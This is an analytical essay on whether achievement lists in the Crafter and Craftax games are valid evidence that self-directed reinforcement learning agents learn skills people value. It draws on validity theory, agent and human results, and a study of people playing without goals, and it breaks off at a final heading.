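# Achievement lists as evidence that self-directed agents learn skills people care about

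## What an achievement count is asked to prove

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of a world, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward. Normally an engineer writes a reward rule that defines the task, such as winning at chess or keeping a balloon on course. A self-directed agent instead computes its own reward, called the intrinsic reward, as it explores a world, usually a game. This reward may depend on how unfamiliar a situation is or on whether the agent has reached a target it set for itself.

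Researchers build self-directed agents in the hope that they will learn a broad range of skills without anyone specifying each one, roughly as children do at play. To test this, they often use an achievement list, a set of events that a designer chooses in advance and that code detects, such as placing a table. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements. Counting achievements takes little effort and lets researchers compare very different agents on the same scale. But people can easily treat evidence that an agent unlocked many achievements as evidence that it taught itself things worth doing, which is a much stronger claim.

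### Curiosity and goals

Self-directed agents come in two main kinds, and only one has goals in a strict sense. The standard account, in the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), separates motivation based on knowledge from motivation based on competence.

Knowledge-based motivation rewards an agent for encountering situations that are new to it, that its internal model predicted badly, or that supply information. This is what people usually mean by a curious agent. Such an agent may end up doing complicated things, because they are often hard to predict. But the survey states explicitly that these methods do not represent goals, meaning outcomes the agent is trying to bring about.

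Competence-based motivation concerns control, and it rewards an agent for solving problems it has set itself. Colas and colleagues call such an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". They define a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*). Here *z* is a compact description of the goal, which the agent can store and feed to its decision-making, and *R* is a goal-achievement function, which takes the state of the world and measures progress towards the goal. If the goal is to move a block to a particular spot, *z* can be the target coordinates, and *R* can return 1 when the block is within a small distance of them and 0 otherwise. If the goal is a sentence such as "grow any blue object", *R* is a classifier for whether the sentence has come true. A skill is a goal together with a policy for reaching it, where a policy is a rule that picks the next action.

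Training runs in a loop. The agent observes its situation, samples a goal, acts with that goal as an input, and stores what happened. It then scores the stored experience with its own *R* and adjusts the policy. Many of these agents also learn from failed attempts by identifying another goal that each attempt would have satisfied. This is called hindsight learning, and through it an agent can learn to deliberately repeat something it first did by accident.

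The survey counts an agent as autotelic if it selects its goals, even if engineers wrote the goal descriptions and achievement functions beforehand. More advanced agents learn those parts too. But the simplest agents that choose "their own goals" are choosing from a list that a person wrote, so if the goals look sensible to people, that is largely because of the person who wrote the list.

### Grading an agent that has no task

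An ordinary reinforcement learning problem is defined by its possible states, the available actions, how those actions change states, the starting conditions and a reward function. A better agent is one that collects more reward. The problem for a self-directed agent is defined in the same way but without the reward function, so anyone who wants to grade the agent has to use a standard from outside the definition.

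Intrinsic reward does not show whether an agent has learned skills people care about. A curious agent earns high reward by encountering many things it could not predict, and an autotelic agent earns it by reaching goals it set for itself, which may be trivial. Colas and colleagues add that the range of things an autotelic agent might learn soon becomes too large for the experimenter to survey, which they consider perhaps the most interesting feature of these agents. They compare the problem to evaluating image generators, where researchers often resort to asking people.

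Ideally, people would evaluate a trained agent by setting it goals and looking for its areas of expertise. But science also needs measures that different laboratories can reproduce, so researchers can use several proxies. They can measure exploration, either by how much of the world the agent covers or by how many interactions it performs from a set the experimenter finds interesting. They can choose relevant goals, keep them out of training, and test the agent on them later. They can treat free exploration as preparation and measure how fast the agent then learns an assigned task. They can examine the agent's internal workings, for instance to check whether it generates goals unlike anything it has seen. They can also add distractions, such as objects the agent cannot control, to test how robust its learning is.

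An achievement count is an exploration measure that tallies interactions somebody picked out as interesting. The survey acknowledges that the experimenter defines this set subjectively, and that the held-out goals are biased towards what the experimenter considers relevant. A somewhat arbitrary list may be good enough for comparing how widely two agents explore. It is a bigger problem when the question is whether an agent's goals match what people care about, because the list already assumes what people care about. A high count shows overlap with one designer's selection, but somebody still has to show that the selection represents people's interests well.

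There is also some reason to expect a mismatch between the skills these agents learn and the skills people care about. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) observed that the goals of autotelic agents tended to be very concrete, mostly requiring the agent to make its input match some target, and that they usually came from effects the agent had already experienced. Human goals are more abstract and varied, and the essay attributes much of the difference to language and culture, which an isolated agent never encounters. The essay argues for a particular remedy and describes the agents of its time, so its observations may not apply to newer designs that draw goals from language models. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) raises a related concern, that an agent that decided everything by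 itself, with no regard for human needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. It proposes letting people influence which goals the agent represents and samples. If that is right, designers have to work to make an agent's skills relevant to people and cannot count on exploration alone to do so.

### Four steps from the count to the conclusion

An argument that starts from a high count and ends with "this agent's goals match what people care about" has to establish four things:

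1. The listed event occurred.
2. The agent can bring it about reliably.
3. The agent was pursuing it as a goal.
4. People care about it.

Each of these can fail even when all the ones before it hold. In Crafter, for example, the player can collect saplings, plant them, and harvest food from them many hundreds of time steps later. Suppose the code records "collect sapling" for an agent.

The safest conclusion to draw from an achievement is usually that the event occurred, because the code reads the game's internal state directly. That conclusion can still be wrong if the success check has a bug, or if a trained model infers success from video or text.

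Even if the check is right, the agent may have been pressing buttons at random and happened to use the "interact" action in the right place, in which case it could not reliably do it again. The natural remedy is to report a success rate, which in Hafner's protocol is the share of training episodes in which the agent unlocks the achievement at least once. That standard is easy to meet in a long episode. Suppose a randomly acting agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collecting a sapling at each step. Over 1,000 steps, its chance of collecting at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If it survives for 3,000 steps, the chance is about 95%. So a success rate needs to be compared with a random baseline, ideally one that gets as many steps, before it is good evidence of control.

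Even if an agent has learned to collect saplings at will, an achievement count alone can't show that it was pursuing them. A curious agent might learn to collect saplings because the change in its inventory was hard to predict, then stop once the change became familiar. By the survey's definition, that agent has no goals, so even a perfect success rate can't show that it was pursuing one. An autotelic agent does have goals, but its goal might have been to reach the lake, and it might have collected saplings out of a habit of pressing "interact" while crossing grass. Researchers can test for this by reading the agent's record of the goals it sampled, or by comparing how often it collects saplings when given that goal and when given an unrelated one.

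Finally, an agent might collect saplings reliably and on purpose in every episode but never plant one. Players want saplings mainly because they turn into food, so an agent that only collects them satisfies the wording of the list item but misses the reason players value it. Adding items for planting and eating would narrow this gap, but finding out whether people consider those items worth pursuing would still require asking them or watching them play.

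A low count is also weak evidence that an agent learned nothing. The agent may have pursued a sensible goal and failed, or mastered something useful that no designer thought to list.

### Validity

Psychologists have long dealt with this sort of problem, because they too use scores they can observe to draw conclusions about things they can't, such as anxiety. They call the issue validity, the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a test score. The classic treatment, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), insists that validity applies to interpretations: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same achievement count can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

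*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI evaluation. It distinguishes a criterion, which one can measure directly, from a construct, which is abstract and which one can only assess through indicators. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. If a system does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, for example, the claim that it can solve textbook linear algebra questions needs fairly little further evidence, but the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert needs far more. On this scheme, "collects a sapling in 60% of episodes" is a criterion, while "has goals that people would recognise as worthwhile" is a rather vague construct, so claiming it requires a lot of evidence.

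Part of that burden concerns coverage, which the literature calls content validity. Cronbach and Meehl describe the usual way to establish it, which is to define the universe of things you are interested in and then sample from it systematically. Benchmark designers often skip this. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the world but has an arbitrary set of rooms. They criticize such benchmarks for using whatever tasks were readily available to the designers. Their case studies are image and language datasets, and they say little about games, but achievement lists are open to the same criticism. In a game, the readily available tasks are events that code can detect. "Collected a sapling" is easy to detect and "built a pleasant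 house" is not, regardless of which players value more. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses the term "thinning the world" for this sort of narrowing towards what is easy to quantify.

Agreement with independent measures is another part. If a score reflects some quality, it should rise and fall with other measures of that quality (convergent validity) but not with measures of unrelated things (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematical reasoning, which has many benchmarks. If they all measure the same ability, their scores should converge to some degree. For a self-directed agent, independent measures might include human ratings of the goals it generated, or its success when a person assigns it a goal. A second achievement list by the same designer, with the same kind of check, would add little.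 For discriminant validity, the sapling arithmetic suggests checking whether the count simply tracks how long the agent stays alive.

A score can have rival explanations. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with vocational aims, then ambition looks like a poor explanation. They also recommend watching people take the test. If pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores could reflect poor reading rather than poor mathematics. Watching an agent hoard saplings would similarly change how we interpret its high score.

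A self-directed agent's high count may result from researchers tuning the agent to the list, an explanation that is easy to overlook because the agent itself never sees the list. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that when a field works for years to improve its results on a popular benchmark, it ends up selecting methods that suit the benchmark. A team can adjust its agent's novelty bonus or goal generator until the count rises, and some human judgement about what matters then reaches the agent through the tuning.

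AI researchers don't reliably check any of this. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting these benchmarks offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Convenience was the only basis for choosing test items in 12.3% of cases and part of the basis in another 27.0%. These figures are for language benchmarks, so they don't show how achievement lists would fare, but I see no reason to assume game designers have been more careful.

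An achievement count can still be useful. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that an imperfect measurement can support a suitably narrow claim, and that a score may be worth using if it predicts something useful, even when nobody agrees on what it measures. If agents with high counts after free exploration later learned assigned tasks faster than agents with low counts, the count would be a sensible way to choose between agents, whatever they had pursued while exploring. Somebody would have to run that comparison, preferably with tasks from outside the list.

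## Crafter: curious agents scored on 22 achievements

Crafter is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which players gather materials and turn them into tools and buildings. Each episode takes place in a newly generated world of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees only a small picture of the area around it, four cells to either side and three above and below, with its inventory underneath. It has 17 actions. Four move the agent, one interacts with whatever is in front of it, one puts it to sleep, one does nothing, and ten place objects or make tools.

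The player has to maintain its health, food, water and rest. The last three fall over time, and the player restores them by eating, drinking and sleeping. If any of these three reaches zero, health starts to drain. Zombies roam the grassland, in larger numbers at night, and skeletons in the caves shoot arrows. The episode ends when health runs out or after 10,000 steps.

### The list and the case for it

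Seven of the 22 achievements are for collecting water, saplings, wood, stone, coal, iron and diamonds. Six are for making a pickaxe and a sword from each of wood, stone and iron. Four are for placing a table, a plant, a stone and a furnace. The other five are for eating a cow, eating a ripe plant, defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton, and waking up after sleep.

Some achievements need no preparation. A player can drink from a lake or pick up a sapling in the first minute. Others form a long chain. To collect a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which is made from wood, coal and iron near both a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, which the player can mine only with a wood pickaxe made at a table. Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, a step that *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) uses to illustrate how one tool gives access to the next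 material. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts up to eight levels of dependency, with the diamond at the deepest level.

Crafter has a rewarded track and an unrewarded one. On the rewarded track, the agent receives +1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, +0.1 for each health point it regains, and -0.1 for each one it loses. On the unrewarded track, it receives no reward from the environment and has to rely on intrinsic reward. Both tracks allow one million steps, and Hafner scores them the same way. A high score on the rewarded track mostly shows that an agent can learn the designer's list when trained on it, so only the unrewarded track gives much evidence about what an agent learns when left to itself.

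Hafner makes three points in favour of the list. The achievements correspond to "semantically meaningful" milestones, such as finding food or building a tool, so readers can tell from the success rates what an agent can do. They also test both breadth and depth of exploration, because some are independent and others depend on earlier ones. Finally, the game puts the player under constant pressure to survive, and an agent that stands still will starve. In many earlier environments, an agent could stay alive by doing nothing, which allowed degenerate ways of earning intrinsic reward.

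The survival argument is the strongest reason to connect the list with human interests. Anyone who plays Crafter has to drink, eat and sleep, whatever else they want to do, so an agent that learns to do these things has learned something that matters in that world. But a curious agent has a reason to drink even if it doesn't value water, because it sees more new things if it stays alive longer.

The claim that the milestones are meaningful rests on Hafner's judgement. That judgement is reasonable, and few players would call finding a diamond pointless, but Hafner didn't ask players which events they cared about. Hafner also declined to sort the achievements into categories such as memory and exploration because the sorting would be subjective, though choosing the 22 achievements was subjective too.

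### How the score works

The Crafter score combines the 22 success rates into one number:

S = exp((1/N) Σ ln(1 + s_i)) − 1

Here s_i is the success rate of achievement i in percent, and N = 22. The score is one less than the geometric mean of the values 1 + s_i. Without the added 1, a single achievement that the agent never unlocked would make the score zero.

The logarithm gives rare successes a lot of weight. If an agent goes from collecting a diamond in 0% of episodes to 1%, the sum grows by ln 2, or about 0.69. If it goes from collecting wood in 90% of episodes to 95%, the sum grows by ln(96/91), or about 0.05. The first improvement adds about thirteen times as much to the sum as the second, though it is a fifth of the size in percentage points.

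Hafner deliberately chose a score that doesn't favour repetition, partly to suit agents trained without rewards. A curious agent may stop performing a task after a few times and move on to another, and a score that favoured repetition would penalize it for exploring well.

The drawback is that the score is a poor measure of reliability. An agent that unlocked every achievement in one episode out of a hundred would score 1.0%, while one that unlocked only three achievements, but did so in every episode, would score about 0.9%. The second agent has three reliable skills. The first has seen more of the game but may have none, because it's hard to tell skill from luck when an achievement is unlocked in only 1% of episodes.

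### What the curious agents did in 2021

Hafner tested two curious agents on the unrewarded track, neither of which represents goals. Random Network Distillation (RND) seeks unfamiliar images. It trains one network to predict the output of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. The predictions are worst for images the agent has rarely seen, so the prediction error can serve as a reward for novelty. Plan2Explore learns a model of how the world behaves, uses it to simulate possible courses of action, and picks those it predicts will yield the most information.

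Hafner trained each agent ten times with different random seeds and compared the results with random play. Plan2Explore scored 2.1%, RND 2.0% and random play 1.6%. The return, the total reward an agent would have collected per episode, was 2.1 for both Plan2Explore and random play, and 0.7 for RND. Both curious agents therefore beat random play on the score, but on the return Plan2Explore only matched it and RND did worse. Hafner considers the score more meaningful because the return covers only the last 100,000 steps of training, by which time a curious agent may have stopped pursuing the things it learned earlier.

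The success rates for individual achievements are more informative than either summary. This table gives some of them, as percentages of episodes, alongside the rates for human experts and for DreamerV2, the agent that earned the highest reward in the paper.

| Achievement | Random | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2 (rewarded) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 93.6 | 7.8 | 47.8 | 92.8 | 73 |
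| Collect sapling | 50.2 | 34.1 | 25.5 | 86.6 | 67 |
| Place plant | 44.6 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 84.4 | 24 |
| Eat plant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Collect drink | 9.3 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 80.0 | 92 |
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 92.7 | 100 |
| Place table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 85.7 | 100 |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 59.6 | 100 |
| Make wood sword | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 40.2 | 45 |
| Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 42.7 | 100 |
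| Collect iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53 |
| Collect diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12 |

Both curious agents drank about five times as often as the random agent, placed a table nearly four times as often and made a wood pickaxe roughly ten times as often. Some of that may come from living longer. Hafner reports the rates without episode lengths, but suggests that Plan2Explore foraged and fought more in order to survive longer. However, the curious agents collected fewer saplings, placed fewer plants and woke up from sleep far less often than the random agent. A longer life would tend to raise these rates too, so the agents' behaviour must also have changed.

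The "wake up" achievement has a large effect on the ranking. A random agent woke up in 93.6% of episodes without having learned anything, probably because it picks the sleep action about once every 17 steps and the action works whenever its energy is below the maximum. To measure the effect, we can recompute the score from the published average rates, first with all 22 achievements and then without "wake up". The table shows both scores and the average number of achievements per episode, which is the sum of the success rates.

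| | Random | RND | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter score, all 22 | 1.54% | 2.02% | 2.13% |
| Crafter score without "wake up" | 1.14% | 1.87% | 1.74% |
| Achievements per episode, all 22 | 2.28 | 1.90 | 2.08 |
| Achievements per episode without "wake up" | 1.34 | 1.82 | 1.60 |

The recomputed scores are close to the published figures but not exact, because Hafner calculated a score for each seed and then averaged the scores, which gives a slightly different result from averaging the rates first.

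The curious agent Plan2Explore scores higher than RND, the other curious agent, with all 22 items included, but lower without "wake up". The difference between them was within the reported spread, so it was weak evidence for ranking them. The ranking changes more when achievements are simply counted per episode. The random agent then comes first, ahead of both learning agents, but falls to last when one item is removed.

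"Wake up" is still a reasonable item, since sleep restores the player's energy and the experts woke up in 73% of their games. But it can be unlocked in very different ways. A person finds a safe cave, blocks the entrance and sleeps through the night, while an agent that presses buttons at random may fall asleep in an open field. Hafner describes the achievement as waking up safely after sleeping, but the high rate for random play shows that unlocking it takes little planning.

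### What the experts did

Hafner also recorded 100 games by five human experts. The experts had read the instructions and practised for several hours, so they were not playing freely as a curious agent does. They scored 50.5% and unlocked all 22 achievements in five of the 100 games.

The experts' score isn't quite comparable with the agents' scores. An agent's success rates cover its whole training, including the early episodes in which it has learned almost nothing, while the experts' rates exclude their practice. This explains some of the gap between 2.1% and 50.5%, but it can't explain all of it, since the experts mined stone in every game and the curious agents did so in about one episode in 200.

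The expert data are more useful for showing which achievements people bother with. The experts placed a plant in 24% of their games, compared with 44.6% of episodes for the random agent and 84.4% for the rewarded DreamerV2. If we treated the experts as the standard of sensible play, a higher success rate on this item would move these agents further from it.

The likely reason is that a sapling provides food only after a long wait, and cows are easier to find. The experts ate a ripe plant in 8% of games, a third of the share in which they planted a sapling. DreamerV2 ate one in 0.1% of episodes, or fewer than one in 500 of those in which it planted. It got a point of reward for planting, and it learned to plant. It may have been on its way to learning the rest, and in a longer run it did. But a count that credits planting and eating separately doesn't show whether an agent that plants saplings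 has started to farm.

The experts made a wood pickaxe in every game but a wood sword in only 45%. Both need a table and some wood, so they could almost certainly have made the sword in the other games too. They seem to have skipped it, often in favour of the stone sword, which they made in 78%. No later achievement depends on the wood sword, and a better weapon was soon available. The Crafter score treats the wood sword and the diamond alike, so making a wood sword in 12% of episodes adds as much to an agent's score as finding a diamond in 12%.

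Five trained players are a small sample, and a low success rate doesn't always mean that players didn't care about an achievement. The experts collected diamonds in only 12% of games, and the obvious explanation is that diamonds are hard to reach. To find out what people want to do in Crafter, researchers need to let them play without an assigned goal, as later work did.

### Behaviour that the list leaves out

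Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, fifty times the normal budget, to see what behavior the game allowed. The agent dug tunnel systems and built bridges across lakes. It dodged skeletons' arrows, blocked them with stones, and sometimes dug through a wall to attack a skeleton from the side. At night it hid in caves, or dug its own and closed the entrance with stones. It sometimes planted many saplings together, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit.

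These are among the most recognizably human behaviors seen in Crafter, but the list has no item for a bridge, a shelter or a plantation. An agent that builds a bridge or shelter gets the same credit for placing a stone as one that drops a stone anywhere, so the two could have the same score.

Hafner describes what the agent did and provides a video, but doesn't report how often it built anything. DreamerV2 was also training on the achievement reward, so it was not self-directed. Shelters and farms helped it survive and collect more reward. They show that training on a short list of achievements can produce useful skills that aren't on the list, and that counting the listed achievements will miss those skills.

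In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) found similar behaviour in agents trained for ten billion steps. Their agents built shelters on water, where zombies couldn't reach them, and laid roads across lakes by placing and removing stones. Such behaviour can be scored. Park and colleagues wrote 15 rules that automatically label events in the game, including building a shelter, digging a tunnel, making a path over water and blocking an attack with a stone. Researchers could add such items to an achievement list, but someone would first have to notice the behaviour and decide that it deserved a rule.

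Park and colleagues also found that rewarding the list had a strange side effect. Without an extra penalty for dying, their agent ended its episodes early once it had no more achievements to unlock. They added a penalty worth ten achievements, after which the agent lived longer and also scored higher, partly because it survived long enough for its crops to ripen. Few people would say the point of a survival game is to unlock every achievement and then stop, though a human player might well do that. The agent valued survival only as far as the reward did, and its near-complete achievement record would not have shown this.

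### Where the two tracks stand now

Scores on the rewarded track have risen since 2021. The official scoreboard, on *Crafter*'s PyPI page, lists rewarded agents that reached 14.5%, 15.6% and 19.4% within one million steps, compared with DreamerV2's 10.0%. The 15.6% came from PPO, a standard learning algorithm that had scored only 4.6% in Hafner's tests with a different image network. That is a good reason to be cautious about the low scores of RND and Plan2Explore too. Hafner ran RND with settings designed for Atari games, and better engineering might have raised its score a good deal.

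Later agents have scored higher. Park and colleagues list a 2025 agent by Dedieu and colleagues at 31.8%. Wizwand's *Environment Interaction on Craftax 1M environment interactions classic*, a leaderboard that collects results from papers, has an entry from May 2026 at 35.6%. It lists the Dedieu agent lower, at 24.9% to 27.9% depending on the version, so these scores are only a rough guide. They also come from Craftax-Classic, a faster reimplementation of Crafter that differs slightly from the original.

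The Dedieu agent has a higher return than human experts (69.7% of the maximum, compared with 65.0%) but a lower score (31.8%, compared with 50.5%). The experts still do better on the rarer achievements, which count for more in the score.

With more training, agents can complete nearly the whole list. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Craftax-Classic and trained PPO on it for a billion steps in 51 minutes on a single graphics processor. The agent reached about 90% of the maximum return. Park and colleagues' agents, which trained for ten billion steps and received a direct description of the game state instead of images, scored 97.3%. Hafner had capped training at a million steps to keep the benchmark from becoming a contest of computing power. Matthews and colleagues object that the cap turned Crafter into a test of how quickly agents learn, and they find it more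 interesting to ask what agents can eventually learn.

Matthews and colleagues then built a harder game, Craftax, with nine floors, 19 kinds of creature and 65 achievements. In early tests they gave every achievement one point, as Crafter does. The agents were usually killed soon after entering the dungeons, so they learned to stay out. To encourage them to go in, the designers sorted the achievements into four classes worth 1, 3, 5 and 8 points. This is a sensible way to design a game, but it shows that an agent's apparent goals can depend heavily on how people set the points.

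Agents remain far from finishing Craftax. After a billion steps, the agents in the original tests had mastered most of the basic achievements and some of the intermediate ones, but had made no progress on the two hardest classes. One of the designers, who knew the rules well, needed about five hours of play to complete everything in a single run. The best entry on Wizwand's *Reinforcement Learning on Craftax 1M environment interactions latest*, also from May 2026, reaches about 7% of the maximum return with a budget of a million steps.

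In the original tests, Matthews and colleagues added RND and two other novelty bonuses to the reward. None raised the total, and one, E3B, lowered it considerably. They suspect that the achievement reward already gave agents enough guidance and that the bonuses distracted them. Similarly, *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) presents a method that explores without any bonus and performs about as well on Craftax as methods that use one. In Crafter itself, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) found that a rewarded agent beat two curious ones on most measures of exploration.

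But the total hid differences in individual achievements. The agent with the E3B bonus was the best at growing and eating a plant, perhaps the hardest achievement in the original Crafter, while the strongest agent overall ignored plants entirely. The strongest agent also became worse at defeating zombies as training went on, because zombies live only on the surface and it was spending its time underground, where it could earn more points. A falling success rate can therefore mean that an agent has found something else to do that earns more reward.

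Some researchers have started to replace the achievement list with a much larger set of goals. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) suggest that the Craftax achievements may be too sparse to learn from, because no existing method has solved the game. They wrote 136 goals for Craftax-Classic and 512 for the full game, and trained agents to reach whichever goal they were given. This tests control more directly than counting achievements does, but it doesn't show whether the goals are worth reaching. The goals include crafting a diamond pickaxe, but also standing next to a tree, which was included because it helps the agent learn.

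The unrewarded track has received much less attention. The official scoreboard lists only the three unrewarded agents from 2021, although it includes rewarded agents from later years. The most notable recent unrewarded agent is C-TeC, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026). C-TeC learns to represent situations so that each one lies close to those that tend to follow it. It then earns intrinsic reward for actions whose consequences lie far away, so it seeks out places where the future is hard to predict. Meaningless noise, such as static on a screen, doesn't attract it in the same way, because the agent can't use noise to learn which situations tend to follow which others.

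On Craftax-Classic, without any achievement reward, C-TeC unlocked more achievements than random play and the curious agents RND, E3B and ICM. On the original Crafter, it clearly outperformed ETD, a recent curiosity method based on how long it takes to get from one situation to another. Curious agents can evidently do better than they did in 2021, but it's hard to say by how much because the Craftax-Classic comparison uses the sum of the success rates instead of the Crafter score. Mohamed and colleagues describe this sum as measuring how many capabilities and useful objects the agent has discovered, but if the 2021 success rates are added up the same way, the random agent comes first. C-TeC did beat random play, so its result has some value, but one would want to see the success rate for each achievement before calling what it unlocked capabilities.

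The comparison with ETD was also somewhat uneven. Mohamed and colleagues tried several configurations of C-TeC and kept the one that performed best overall, but ran ETD with its published settings. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025), which introduced ETD, appears to have tested it on Crafter as a bonus on top of the achievement reward, so those settings may not suit an agent that receives no achievement reward. Choosing among configurations may also have tuned C-TeC to the achievement list.

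## People playing without an assigned goal

If Crafter's achievements capture what people care about in that world, then people who have never seen the list should still complete many of them. Hafner's experts can't show whether this happens, because they had read the instructions and practised for hours. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, researchers put adults, children and learning agents in Crafter and gave the people no objective.

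### Adults and children in Crafter

The researchers recruited 24 adults at the University of California, Berkeley, and 51 children aged 6 to 12 at the Bay Area Discovery Museum. They excluded anyone who didn't finish a single episode or who got a lot of advice from onlookers, and they dropped the children under eight because the game was too hard for them. That left 26 children with a mean age of 9.4. Most of the players had played Minecraft before (77% of the children and 54% of the adults).

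Each player watched a short video explaining the controller buttons, then played for as long as they liked, up to 20 minutes. Nobody told the players about the achievements, and the screen showed no score. The researchers made the game easier by lengthening the daylight, and removed five of the most advanced actions so that the rest would fit on a handheld controller. Removing those actions presumably made some of Hafner's 22 achievements impossible.

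The players still had strong hints about the achievement list. Several buttons in Crafter have a single purpose, such as placing a table, so a video that explains the buttons also shows that players can place tables. One player asked aloud how to make a wooden pickaxe. Anyone who knew Minecraft could have guessed much of what comes next.

The researchers measured exploration in five ways: the average share of achievements unlocked per episode, the share unlocked at least once over all episodes, the share of the map visited, breadth, and depth. Breadth counts achievements level by level up to the first incomplete level of the dependency tree, and depth is the deepest level reached. For comparison, they trained one agent on the achievement reward and two on curiosity, each for a million steps. Of the two curious agents, NovelD seeks the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar situations, and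 APT tries to spread its experience over as many different situations as possible.

Adults beat the curious agents on all five scores and the children on all but breadth. The rewarded agent roughly matched the adults on achievements per episode, the score closest to its own reward. But the agents needed over a hundred times as many steps as people to reach similar results. People often unlocked achievements quickly in their first 500 steps, about 100 seconds of play.

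People unlocked many achievements without being told to, which is some evidence in favour of the list. However, the early achievements are easy, and a random agent unlocks several of them too. Children were also much more likely than adults to quit early, and some quit while making very rapid progress. They may have wanted to see the rest of the museum, but a rising achievement count evidently did not guarantee that a child wanted to keep playing.

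A bigger problem is that four of the five scores come from the list. The list leaves out meaningful changes, such as the bridges and shelters built in Hafner's long training run, although the researchers write that achievements mark every meaningful change under the player's control. A child who spent 20 minutes walling off a pond would have scored badly. The scores therefore measure how far free players get through Hafner's list, but not how much of their play it leaves out.

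The researchers transcribed what 17 children and 23 adults said to themselves while playing, and used the language model GPT-3.5 to classify each remark as a goal, a question or neither. Among players who made at least five remarks, children stated goals in 21% of them and adults in 10%. The ten children in this group tended to earn more achievements per episode when a larger share of their remarks stated goals (a correlation of 0.8). There was no such correlation for adults, or for the share of remarks that were questions.

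With only ten children, a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95, and the researchers call the finding preliminary. Stating goals may help children focus, as they suggest, but children who already knew Minecraft might also have found it easier both to name a goal and to reach it.

Many of the quoted goals sound like items on the list, such as getting stones, getting the tree and needing meat. But one player proposed to "figure out what happens when i die", which the model classified as a goal, and no Crafter achievement covers it. The researchers report how often players stated goals, but not how many of those goals the list covers. Counting them would be a fairly direct test of whether the list matches what people set out to do, and someone could still do it with the published transcripts and recorded games.

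### Entropy, information gain and empowerment

The same study compared the achievement scores with three quantities that engineers often use as intrinsic rewards. These quantities are easiest to understand through a toy game with four situations and four buttons.

Entropy measures how evenly a player's time is spread over different situations. If *p*(*s*) is the share of time spent in situation *s*, the entropy is −Σ *p*(*s*) log *p*(*s*). With logarithms to base 2, a player who divides 100 steps equally among four situations has an entropy of 2 bits. A player who spends 97 steps in one situation and one step in each of the others has about 0.24 bits.

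Information gain measures how much a player learns about how the world works. The researchers approximated it by counting how often a player had tried each button in each situation, then adding up log(1 + *N*) for each count *N*. Pressing a button for the first time in a situation adds 1 to the total, and pressing it for the hundredth time adds about 0.014, whether or not the button does anything.

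Empowerment measures how much influence the player has over what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the player's action and the next situation, or how much an observer could learn from the result about which button the player pressed. If a game has four buttons and each leads to a different situation, empowerment is 2 bits. If one button cuts wood and the other three do nothing, there are only two possible results, so empowerment is 1 bit. If no button does anything, empowerment is zero.

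For both adults and children, achievement-based scores correlated positively with entropy and empowerment, but not with information gain. The researchers suggest that a player can gain a lot of "information" by trying every button everywhere, even though most of those attempts do nothing. Adults had the highest entropy and empowerment, and they tied with children for the highest information gain. NovelD and the rewarded agent had similar entropy and empowerment, and both had more empowerment than the children. APT came last among the trained agents on all three quantities, including entropy, which its reward was supposed to encourage.

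Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. The researchers conclude that novelty may be the more useful guide early in exploration, and control later.

Some of the correlation with achievements probably comes from how the researchers defined a situation. They defined it by what the player was facing, what the player was carrying, and whether health, food, water or energy had just gone up, and most achievements change one of these. A player who makes a pickaxe therefore enters a new situation, which tends to raise entropy. The player can then learn what the buttons do there, which raises total empowerment. The correlation doesn't show that people were trying to maximize either quantity, or that they valued the listed events most.

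### Measuring similarity to human players

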